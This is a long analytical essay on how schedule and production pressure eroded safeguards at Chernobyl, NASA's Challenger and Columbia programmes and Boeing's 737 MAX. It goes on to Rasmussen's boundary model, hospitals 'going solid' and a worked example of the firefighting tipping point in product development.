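At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the plant's staff. INSAG worked with the Soviet team on the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, which appeared the following month. INSAG found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to construct others. Six years later, it withdrew or revised many of the specific charges.

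| Charge against the operators in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
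| They disabled protection against low water in the steam drums | A second level of protection still worked |
| They ran the reactor with too small a margin | True, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

The first doubts came late in 1986, when analysts outside the Soviet Union used the data from Vienna to model the accident. Some found that steam alone could not easily explain the rise in power that the Soviet scientists had published, and suggested the rods as another mechanism. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod effect at a conference in 1987. In 1991, reports by the Shteynberg commission and a second Soviet group set out much of what Soviet engineers had known before the accident. INSAG wrote that its first account would have been different if the experts in Vienna had disclosed the design of the rods.

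Some people in Moscow had understood the problem within days. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led the RBMK safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to the institute's director, A. P. Aleksandrov, blaming the design of the core rather than the operators. Later that month experts from the Ministry of Power also listed the rods among the causes. In June Aleksandrov, whose institute shared responsibility for the reactor's design, chaired two meetings of a government council, which blamed the accident on staff errors alone. According to the commission, these decisions led to the one-sided account that the IAEA received.

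INSAG-7 still described the operators' critical actions as "most ill judged" and noted that they had left the control rods in positions where even well-designed rods would have worked poorly. The commission was more lenient about the low power, because no rule forbade it, but stricter about the emergency cooling, which it counted as a violation.

Experts also still disagreed about what set off the rise in power. INSAG thought the rods were probably decisive but conceded that nobody knew for certain. The design institute calculated that the rods alone could not have caused enough damage. The commission rejected this, partly because the models were so sensitive to their starting values. In one, varying the initial power distribution by up to 20% changed the rate of increase from 400 to 1,000 megawatts per second. A critic in Nuclear Engineering International disputed the assumption that the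 high flow had made the water start boiling at the bottom of the core.

### Safety culture

INSAG coined the term "safety culture" in its work on the accident to describe the approach to safety that should prevail at a nuclear plant. It developed the idea in a separate 1991 report, *Safety Culture*. INSAG said that a safety culture begins with national law, which sets out who is responsible for what, and that managers create it mainly through their own attitudes. It also requires total dedication from everyone whose work affects safety.

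By 1992 INSAG had found the same deficiency among Soviet designers, builders, manufacturers and regulators as among the people in the control room. Until 1984, the agency that supervised nuclear safety was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, and the commission did not consider it independent even afterwards. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, by contrast, gave its technical authority and auditors the power to stop certification.

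Safety culture is a useful description but a weak explanation. INSAG's clearest example was the emergency cooling system, which stayed disconnected for more than eleven hours although the test needed it off only briefly. The long disconnection probably shows that people at the plant took safeguards lightly, but it made no difference to the explosion. A clear sign of poor safety culture may therefore play no part in causing an accident.

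### Pressure without a competitor

In *Organizational Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue that catastrophes can happen even when competition is weak or absent, so AI developers could have serious accidents even if they were not racing each other. They say Chernobyl happened "in the absence of external pressures", because it was a state-run project that did not face international competition. They make the same argument about the space shuttle *Challenger*, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, and the anthrax that escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk the same year and killed at least 66 people.

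The conclusion is reasonable, but Chernobyl supports it only if "external pressures" means competition. The grid controller was outside the plant, and his request kept the reactor running for nine more hours. INSAG listed a regulatory regime "unable to counter pressures for production" among the broader problems. In a planned economy, a power station can be under pressure without any rival, because it has to deliver what the plan and the grid require. The laboratory in Sverdlovsk is also an awkward example, since armies usually do such research with an enemy in mind.

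Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside also rely on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that complex systems are bound to have accidents because nobody can foresee how all their parts will interact. At Three Mile Island, for instance, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown the operators that a valve was closed. Chernobyl fits this theory less well because, although the operators could not have foreseen what the shutdown button would do, engineers had measured the effect in 1983 and written letters about it.

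Whether a safeguard was cut to save time is the hardest of the four questions to answer here. The plant put Unit 4 into service without the turbine test, but there is no evidence that a deadline was the reason. The reactor then produced electricity for more than two years while the system remained unproven. The omission contributed to the accident only indirectly. The explosion happened because staff were still trying to prove that the turbine could power the pumps in an emergency, in a reactor whose state they did not understand, and not because the turbine had failed to do so in a real one.

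Haste may explain why the operators continued at 200 megawatts. The commission thought that a long-standing habit of reaching the set goal at all costs had played a role that night. But haste does not account for a shutdown system that could strengthen the reaction, or for the designers' decision to leave it that way. The design put economy ahead of safety, and engineers underestimated a danger they had already measured. The operators did not know about this danger because of poor communication and secrecy. The real causes of the Leningrad accident never reached the people who ran the other RBMKs, and the warning about the rods never reached the control room in a form the operators could use.

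The commission also described how the same disaster could have happened without a test or a broken rule. A reactor could be running at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods when an automatic system cut its power to 200 or 300 megawatts. Within about an hour, xenon could reduce the margin to fewer than 15 rods. The instructions then required the operators to shut the reactor down, and the shutdown could destroy it.

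## Launch schedules and a rival aircraft: the space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX

NASA lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 and the shuttle *Columbia* in February 2003. Seven people died each time. In both periods NASA was working mainly to its own launch dates, and no rival was about to overtake it. Boeing, by contrast, was trying to catch up with Airbus when it designed the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

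### More flights than NASA could prepare

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make space travel routine and economical, which required many flights a year. One early plan was for a mission a week. In 1985 NASA flew nine missions and projected 24 a year by 1990. It scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, concluded that nine flights had already strained the system and that NASA could probably not have managed 15. The National Academies later estimated that three shuttles could sustain eight to ten flights a year, provided that spare parts were available and nothing major broke.

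Spare parts were very scarce because NASA had for years put off buying them to pay for things that seemed more urgent. Postponing one $11.2 million purchase in 1986 would have meant paying the same sum in 1987 and another $21.6 million in 1988. Technicians took parts from one shuttle to use in another, including 45 of the roughly 300 parts that *Challenger* needed before its last flight. The two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Some contract workers at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida were working 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the accident, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned lift-off.

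Flights also followed each other too quickly for engineers to learn from one before the next. NASA held *Challenger*'s main readiness review on 15 January 1986, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors found fresh damage to a seal on the earlier shuttle's boosters.

The pressure to launch came from the flight rate and from NASA's commitments to the customers whose satellites it carried. The Rogers Commission looked for outside pressure on the decision and found none. It found no evidence for a rumour that officials wanted the crew in orbit for a live link during the president's State of the Union address.

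### How burnt O-rings became normal

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The Rogers Commission established that on 28 January 1986 the seals in the lowest joint of *Challenger*'s right booster failed and hot gas escaped. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

Engineers had known for years that the joint was weak. In a 1977 test, it opened slightly under pressure instead of closing as the designers had expected, which could keep the second O-ring from sealing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called for a redesign. In December 1982, Marshall formally stopped counting the second ring as a backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two shuttle managers later told the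 Rogers Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. The official who signed it denied any connection.

The events that followed are the standard example of Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance. In four steps, damage to the O-rings "incrementally became redefined as normal" (*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, 2006).

1. *An anomaly appears.* The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. In February 1984 a shuttle came back with two of them partly eaten away.
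2. *Engineers analyse it.* Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed.
3. *Managers accept it as within tolerance.* NASA approved the next flight on the basis of this margin of about 5%, accepting that some erosion might occur.
4. *It becomes the new baseline.* Staff stopped reporting erosion to the shuttle programme's managers as an anomaly. Reviewers compared new damage with earlier damage instead of with the original design, which allowed none.

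The cycle then repeated with worse damage. In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments, and heat reached a second ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely, but that the condition, though "not desirable", was "acceptable". Marshall's managers saw an 18-page analysis, which had been reduced to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature by the time it reached the top-level review.

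That April a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, because it had never sealed. Managers blamed the prelaunch leak check, in which technicians blew air into the joint, and raised the air pressure so that the check would catch a bad ring. They knew that higher pressure also blew holes in the putty protecting the rings, and that hot gas came through those holes. The check became a main cause of damage to the nozzle seals. That damage had already gone from 12% of flights to 56% after an earlier increase in pressure, and it reached 88% after this one.

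In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint that required the problem with the booster seals to be addressed before each flight. He waived it for the next six flights in a row, and his superiors did not know about the constraint. In December a director at Marshall wanted old problems closed, so Brian Russell of Thiokol asked to have this one closed, although nobody had fixed the seals. When the commission's chairman asked him why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the Challenger launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, an entry that Mulloy later called a mistake.

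In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that they could lose a flight. The company set up a task force, but in October one of its managers began a report with the word "HELP!" because only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the task force and the manufacturing staff were busy with other work. NASA headquarters had received a detailed briefing in August. The Rogers Commission thought the briefing should have been enough to make NASA correct the problem before flying again, but Thiokol and Marshall had advised that it was safe to keep flying while they sped up work on a fix.

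### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or more, and that evening they explained why in a teleconference with NASA managers at Marshall and Kennedy.

A cold O-ring is stiff, and Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with one to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In Thiokol's tests the previous year, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact as the metal moved away from it. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real booster the ring had a fraction of a second to seal. But the engineers could not calculate how cold was too cold, and someone on the call pointed out that seals had also leaked on a launch at 75°F.

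George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. People at Kennedy heard Mulloy ask whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Mulloy later told the Rogers Commission that the remark was taken out of context, and that he had been objecting to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague went on arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager present then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which Thiokol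 could not do.

This reversal of the burden of proof mattered so much because the data were inconclusive. A launch with inconclusive data goes ahead if the contractor has to show that it is unsafe, but not if the contractor has to show that it is safe.

A chart that included the undamaged flights might have settled the argument. The managers compared only the flights with damaged joints, which had taken place at 53 to 75°F, so temperature seemed not to matter. But all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

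The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. The top launch officials never heard about the engineers' objections, and the launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about them.

### Did managers knowingly trade safety for the schedule?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argues that NASA's managers mostly followed the rules, and that this was the problem. Many people concluded that the managers had known the danger and gambled because they were behind schedule, and Vaughan suspected something similar until her research changed her mind. A waiver was an ordinary procedure with paperwork and reviews, and accepting a calculated risk was normal engineering in a vehicle full of such risks. NASA's engineers expected arguments to come with numbers, but Boisjoly's evidence was an observation about soot. In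 Vaughan's view, production pressure had shaped what everyone saw as reasonable long before that night, so nobody needed to choose consciously between safety and the schedule.

Some of the testimony supports her. NASA had called off the launch that same day because of crosswinds. Managers who cared only about the date would have been reluctant to do that. Hardy was willing to let Thiokol's advice stop the flight. Mulloy described a launch constraint as a duty to present the data at each review and check that the data stayed within past experience, and he had done his job by that standard.

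Vaughan's account works less well for Thiokol. The Rogers Commission found that its managers changed their minds at Marshall's urging, against the views of their own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". This looks more like a deliberate concession, although the manager who led the private discussion said Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. Vaughan is more convincing about the four years of reviews than about the last half-hour. If she is right about those years, replacing the managers would not have been enough, because careful successors would have inherited the same baseline.

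The evidence from *Challenger* is therefore strong on three of the four questions. The schedule pressure is well documented, the launch constraint was a named safeguard that should have stopped the flights, and managers repeatedly waived it. The evidence is weaker on why they waived it. Apart from the disputed 1983 waiver, there is little direct evidence that anyone set the O-ring problem aside to save time. The stronger evidence is indirect. Grounding the shuttle for a redesign would have ruined the flight schedule, and nobody in authority proposed it.

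### Columbia and the February 2004 date

NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster joint, and the new joint worked. NASA also stopped launching commercial satellites and created a safety office at its headquarters, but the office did not get the direct authority over safety work that the Rogers Commission had recommended. In the decade before 2003, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected behaviour had all returned by the eve of the second accident.

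This time the anomaly was insulating foam, which broke off the shuttle's large external fuel tank during launch, sometimes in pieces the size of a briefcase. The designers had considered this dangerous because a thumbnail could mark parts of the shuttle's heat shield, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted. But shuttles kept returning with dents, and staff came to treat the dents as a repair job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers did not classify the strike as a serious anomaly and let the next flights go ahead before anyone had finished the analysis.

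*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003, and a piece of foam from the same part of the tank struck its left wing. Engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing, but managers refused. Once again the engineers had to prove there was a danger, which they could not do without photographs. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up.

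NASA had meanwhile committed to launching Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was badly over budget. In a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), the Board wrote that the White House and Congress had in effect put NASA "on probation", and that NASA's managers saw an on-time launch as proof that their approach worked. The managers dismissed any suggestion that the date would be hard to meet. Meeting it required ten flights in sixteen months, and the workload in the last five months would have matched the workload when *Challenger* was lost. NASA distributed a screen saver that counted down to the launch. The Board called the date an artificial requirement, because nothing about the station would have failed if Node 2 had arrived later.

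The Board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, said that every manager denied there was any schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). Managers who set a date may honestly see it as a goal, while the people who have to meet it lose the time they would have used to raise a problem.

The Node 2 target date helps explain why nobody reopened the question of foam after the October 2002 strike, because treating that strike as serious would have delayed the following flights and therefore Node 2. It cannot explain why NASA had come to tolerate foam loss, because shuttles had been losing foam since the early 1980s and the target was barely two years old. During *Columbia*'s flight, the head of the mission management team was concerned about what the new strike would mean for the next launch, but she and her colleagues still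 seem to have believed that foam could not bring down a shuttle. NASA did skip a safeguard, the analysis that should have come before the next flight after the October strike. The Board said only that the schedule had influenced such decisions.

The lesson of the 1986 Challenger accident lasted for the part that had failed, but not for how NASA judged other parts. At a press conference in August 2003, Administrator Sean O'Keefe, who had often mentioned the February date, accepted that he was accountable, according to SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference on the Space Shuttle Columbia* (2003). When the shuttle flew again in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off the tank, and NASA stopped flights for almost a year. According to a critique published by SpaceRef, NASA had loosened some of its own standards so that it would appear to have met the goals for returning to flight.

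### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 and Airbus's A320 are the two main aircraft on the world's short and medium routes. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version with new engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer to develop than a 737 with new engines. Then in July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. A hundred of the Boeings were to be 737s with new engines, which Boeing had not yet decided to build. Boeing's board approved the new model, the 737 MAX, at the end of August.

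The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the fullest account of what followed, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, using internal documents from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing made this a goal of the programme and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required the training.

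The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was already high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the first version, MCAS acted only if the aircraft was at a steep angle to the oncoming air and under high g-force. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, dropped the g-force condition and let it move the tail about four times as far. MCAS now depended on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, and a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

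Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. At a meeting in 2013, employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more training. In 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff who made this decision did not know how powerful the software had become.

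This was partly because the FAA delegates much of its checking to Boeing's own employees, who act on the agency's behalf. The committee found several cases in which these employees knew about a problem and did not tell the FAA, including the slow reaction in the simulator. NASA's managers had at least heard from Thiokol's engineers before they launched the shuttle, whereas some of the most important warnings about the MAX never reached anyone outside Boeing.

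On 29 October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots, who had never heard of the software, tried to counter it until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the motor that moves the tail, and the MAX kept flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, the FAA estimated that about 15 more MAX aircraft could crash over the life of the fleet if the software was not corrected. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the MAX, and the grounding lasted twenty months in the United States.

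The House committee concluded that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Managers kept a countdown clock in a meeting room. They cut thousands of planned hours from avionics tests, flight-test support and the engineering simulator. They also rejected a system for cross-checking airspeed, which Boeing's larger 787 already had, because of its cost and the training it might require. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged his superiors to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes, but they did not.

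Boeing replied that it had made mistakes and learned hard lessons from the two accidents. It said it had cooperated fully with the committee and that the redesigned aircraft had gone through intensive review. In 2019 it had told the *New York Times* that a process lasting several years could hardly be considered rushed. Boeing rejected any link between Pierson's concerns and the crashes, and investigators did not trace either crash to the assembly line.

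Boeing has a point about the schedule, since the MAX took five and a half years from the board's approval to certification, which is not unusually short for a new version of an existing aircraft. But Airbus's head start also led Boeing to modify an old design instead of starting afresh, and it made a promise of cheap training valuable to customers. That promise gave people at Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Concealment also played a part, and haste does not excuse it. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with US prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, although a jury later acquitted one of them.

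Of these cases, the source of the pressure is clearest for the MAX, because a rival's announcement and a customer's order practically fixed the date of the launch decision. The safeguard Boeing most plainly avoided was simulator training, more to save airlines money than to save itself time. It is uncertain whether training would have prevented the crashes. The Ethiopian pilots knew about MCAS and still lost control, and American investigators thought the official Ethiopian report paid too little attention to what the crew did. But on both flights the sensor on the other side of the aircraft was working, and software that compared the two sensors, as Boeing's corrected version does, would not have acted on the false reading. There is less evidence that Boeing relied on one sensor because it was short of time. Its mistaken belief that pilots would react quickly explains the choice at least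 as well.

After the first accident, Boeing and the FAA still kept the aircraft in service while they worked on a repair, much as NASA had done with the shuttle and its O-rings. Boeing did not recommend simulator training for all MAX pilots until January 2020. Four years later, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because factory workers had not put back the four bolts that held it.

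## How a temporary rush becomes permanent: the models

NASA and Boeing each repaired the part that had failed and later had trouble with a different one. Two models help explain why such organisations keep returning to danger. In the first, ordinary attempts to save money and effort use up a safety margin that nobody can see. In the second, which comes from product development, skipping work creates extra work later, so one crisis can leave a team permanently short of time.

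### Three boundaries

Rasmussen pictured an organisation as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes broke; beyond the second, its staff have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, they lose control of the process and may have an accident. Within these boundaries, people can do the same job in many ways. They constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of molecules in a gas.

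Two pressures give these movements a direction. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for ways to do the job with less effort. Both lead away from the first two boundaries and so towards the third, even if nobody wants to take a risk. In this way, many people doing their normal work create the conditions for an accident, and a small, ordinary variation in what somebody does can then set it off. Rasmussen thought that if this person had acted differently, something else would very likely have triggered the accident later.

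A firm can estimate from its accounts how close it is to bankruptcy, and staff complaints show when the workload is too high, but the third boundary is much harder to locate. The physician Richard Cook and Rasmussen applied the model to hospitals, and they point out in *Going solid* (2005) that only accidents show unambiguously where this boundary is. Organisations therefore draw their own line short of where they think the danger begins. When people notice that they have crossed it, they hurry back and call the crossing a near miss. If they cross it repeatedly and nothing happens, they start to treat crossing it as normal, which is Vaughan's normalization of deviance. A painful, well-publicised accident moves the line back in one step, but it may creep outwards again in the years without accidents.

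Adding more safety margin may not help for long. Rasmussen cites studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes adapted their driving and used up some of the added safety. Safety campaigns counter the pressure to save money and effort, but only while someone keeps running them. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation was and let them practise near it, but someone has to be able to find that boundary first.

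Rasmussen supported the model with court reports on several disasters, including the chemical accidents at Flixborough in England and Bhopal in India, the Zeebrugge ferry and Chernobyl. He thought the reports showed organisations moving towards an accident as competition pushed them to cut costs. Chernobyl is a poor fit because the plant had no competitor. Its control rods were also dangerous from the start, so the model explains the habits of the plant's staff better than the reactor's design.

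### When the slack runs out

Cook and Rasmussen also described how an organisation "goes solid" when it has no spare capacity left. They borrowed the term from nuclear engineers, who use it for a boiler that has filled completely with water and become hard to control.

In one large American hospital, surgeons were finishing a routine operation when the recovery room was too full to take the patient. One of the people in it should have been in intensive care, but no bed was free there. A patient in intensive care was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward was full too. One man on the ward was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him, so the end of the operation depended on when that relative arrived. The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks, with senior managers helping to decide who got which bed.

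Normally a busy hospital unit can get help from other units. Once every unit is full, a small delay in one causes problems in all of them, and the organisation can quickly move much closer to the accident boundary. Staff also begin to hide what little slack they have, for example by claiming that a free bed still needs cleaning. Managers may tolerate this because a full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

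Short-term solutions can then become habits. Cook and Rasmussen describe hospital staff who anesthetized a patient, then called off his operation because the intensive-care bed they were counting on did not become free. The staff had started without a bed because doing so had become routine.

Each such shortcut is usually sensible on its own. Erik Hollnagel calls the choice behind it the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off. People cannot maximise both, because time spent preparing a task cannot also be spent doing it. *The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013) gives the example of air traffic controllers who save 1.7 seconds by shortening the standard wording when they first speak to an arriving pilot. With 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 radio messages for each, saving even one second per message frees more than 11 minutes of radio time every hour. AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), a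 review of Hollnagel's book on the subject, lists some of the unofficial rules people use to justify such savings, such as that somebody else will check the work later, or that the team must finish before a rival does and so cannot follow every procedure in detail. Forbidding all shortcuts would not work, since following every rule to the letter slows work so much that unions use it as a form of strike. But Hollnagel adds that being efficient later requires being thorough now, so a team that always chooses speed will eventually slow down.

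### Firefighting

Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001), in *Past the Tipping Point*, studied how a temporary rush becomes permanent in product development. They researched large American manufacturing firms for more than five years, beginning with case studies in the car, telecommunications, semiconductor and recreational-products industries. One of the four companies then let them follow three consecutive model years. Three researchers spent over fifteen months there in total, watching launches, reading problem logs and interviewing every team that completed a product.

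At the recreational-products company, a product called Project X started late, after managers postponed another product and needed something to fill the gap. The team rushed through the early planning and moved on to the design, which seemed to be going well, so the marketing department asked for more features. Then, only a few months before the launch, the prototypes turned out to have serious flaws. The developers worked almost without a break and carried parts to the test stations by hand, and Project X came out on time. The company was pleased, and one manager said, "We are a good fourth-quarter team."

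The researchers call this *firefighting*, which means moving people from early work on the next product to late repairs on the current one. Repenning and colleagues concluded that the late problems resulted largely from earlier firefighting, although companies usually blame them on customers who change their minds or on unreliable suppliers.

In their basic model, a company launches one product a year and takes two years to develop each one. In the first year staff find out what customers want and whether the technology works, and in the second they design and test the product, so the company is always finishing one product while preparing another. When it is short of people, it prioritizes the product closest to launch. This repairs the current product but leaves the next one badly prepared. A year later that product has more faults, and repairing them takes people away from the product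 after it.

The cycle can also run the other way, since a well-prepared product needs fewer repairs and leaves more time for the next. In the researchers' example, a company that does 60% of its early work this year will do about 75% next year and almost all of it the year after. A company that does only 40% will manage about 25% next year and eventually none. The *tipping point* lies between these two levels. Once a company postpones more work than that, its backlog grows by itself instead of clearing. A small difference in initial preparation can therefore leave one company doing almost all of its early work and an otherwise identical company doing none.

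To see what a single crisis would do, the researchers simulated a healthy company and increased its workload for one year. After a 20% increase, quality fell and then recovered. After a 25% increase, it never recovered, even though the workload had returned to normal. These percentages depend on the model's settings, so they cannot be used as thresholds for a real company, but Repenning and colleagues report that more realistic versions gave the same general results. Repenning's *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (2001) presents a formal version of the model and concludes that companies with several projects at once are far more vulnerable than people realise. David Ford of Texas A&M University and a co-author later extended the idea to single projects, in which repairs can overwhelm progress in a similar way.

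Managers rarely learn from experience how firefighting works, because extra people quickly improve the project in trouble, while the damage to other projects may take years to appear and is hard to trace back. By then managers can see that the developers are neglecting the early work, so they conclude that the developers are lazy, and the developers conclude that their managers set impossible goals. Engineers also earn promotions for rescuing late projects, but get no such recognition for preventing the problems months earlier. A senior manager told the researchers that when an engineer saves a late project, "we make a hero out of that person".

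### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a tipping point arises. A team has 100 units of effort in each release cycle. It needs 40 for early safety work on the next release and 40 for late repairs on the current one, which leaves 20 spare. Repairs take priority, and each unit of early work that the team skips adds 2 units of repairs in the next cycle.

If the team skips *u* units in one cycle, it will need 40 + 2*u* units for repairs in the next. That leaves 60 − 2*u* for the early work, which needs 40, so the amount it skips next time is

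*u*(next) = 2*u* − 20,

kept between 0 and 40, because the team cannot skip less than nothing or more than all of the early work. The tipping point is 20. A team that skips exactly 20 units will skip 20 again in every later cycle.

Now suppose that a crisis in the first cycle makes the team skip either 15 or 25 units, and that no further crisis follows.

| Cycle | Repairs needed (15 skipped at first) | Early work skipped | Repairs needed (25 skipped at first) | Early work skipped |
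|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| 2 | 70 | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 120 | 40 |

The team recovers from the smaller shock in two cycles, but the larger one makes the rush permanent. By the fourth cycle, the team does no early safety work. It needs 120 units for repairs and has only 100, so it must release the product with some known faults. Someone who joined in that cycle would see a team that was always in a hurry, with no current emergency to explain it.

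Shorter cycles make it easier for a shock to tip the team. If a cycle is 10% shorter and each release still needs the same work, the team has 90 units of effort and the formula becomes 2*u* − 10. The tipping point falls from 20 to 10, and a shock of 15, which used to clear, now grows to 20, 30 and 40. With 80 units of effort there is no slack, so even one skipped unit grows to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and one cycle later the team is skipping everything. Repenning and colleagues found the same relationship in their model, where the more fully a company uses its staff, the smaller the shock needed to tip it. A team that makes each release smaller when it shortens the cycle would lose much less of its slack.

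The result also depends on how much work skipping creates later. In the example, skipping one unit saves one unit now and adds two in the next cycle. If it added less than one, the backlog would shrink by itself after any shock, and there would be no tipping point. Skipping preparation plausibly creates more work than it saves when a fault becomes harder to repair later in the design. This is less certain for safety tests, because a team that skips a test and ships a hidden fault may have no extra repairs to do for years, so it does not get busier. Rasmussen's model then explains the lasting neglect better, because without an accident the team has no sign that anything is missing. A test that finds faults early enough to save repairs is closer to the work that Repenning and colleagues studied.

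### Getting out

Working harder achieves little in the example. A stuck team that works 20% overtime has 120 units of effort, and repairs use all of them. It would need more than 140 units in a single cycle to do enough early work to get below the tipping point. With less overtime, it might do a little early work, but it would slide back once the overtime ended.

Cancelling a release works much better. If the team drops the current product before it starts on the repairs, it can do all 40 units of early work for the next one and returns to normal. Skipping one release date also works, because the team then has 200 units of effort over two cycles to do 160 units of work.

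Delaying a product helps only if it reduces the total workload for a time. Repenning and colleagues warn against postponing one troubled product while leaving all the other dates unchanged, because the late product still takes up people's time and the company has two products to finish the following year. They recommend extending the model year or skipping one, and revising the plan for every project that has lent people to the late product. They are also sceptical of two other popular remedies. A team in trouble has no time to learn new tools, and fixing only the important faults leaves customers dissatisfied, which puts more pressure on the next product.

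To prevent firefighting, the researchers advise companies to keep some staff unassigned and to cancel badly prepared projects before detailed design begins. Cancelling just before the launch is too late, because the firefighting has already happened. They want a fixed limit on the number of projects that enter the design phase, one that managers cannot change, because they expect managers would use any discretion to add projects. By this standard, the company that launched Project X should probably have cancelled it, even though it was very pleased with the launch. The evidence for the cancellation policy comes mainly from simulations, and the researchers concede that people in research and development often hear advice to do fewer projects but rarely follow it.

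### Organisations that kept their margins

Some organisations work under heavy load for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, whose members included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began to study what they called *high-reliability organisations*. The group studied workplaces including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, and went along on long missions to observe the crews. Karl Weick was another leading contributor to this research.

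Rasmussen reports the researchers' finding that the carrier crew organised itself in three ways, depending on the situation. In quiet periods it followed formal rank. During intense operations it switched to an arrangement in which many people's functions overlapped, so that one person could catch another's error. It had a third arrangement for emergencies. The researchers had expected the navy's rapid turnover of staff to be a weakness, but concluded that it helped the crew to keep learning.

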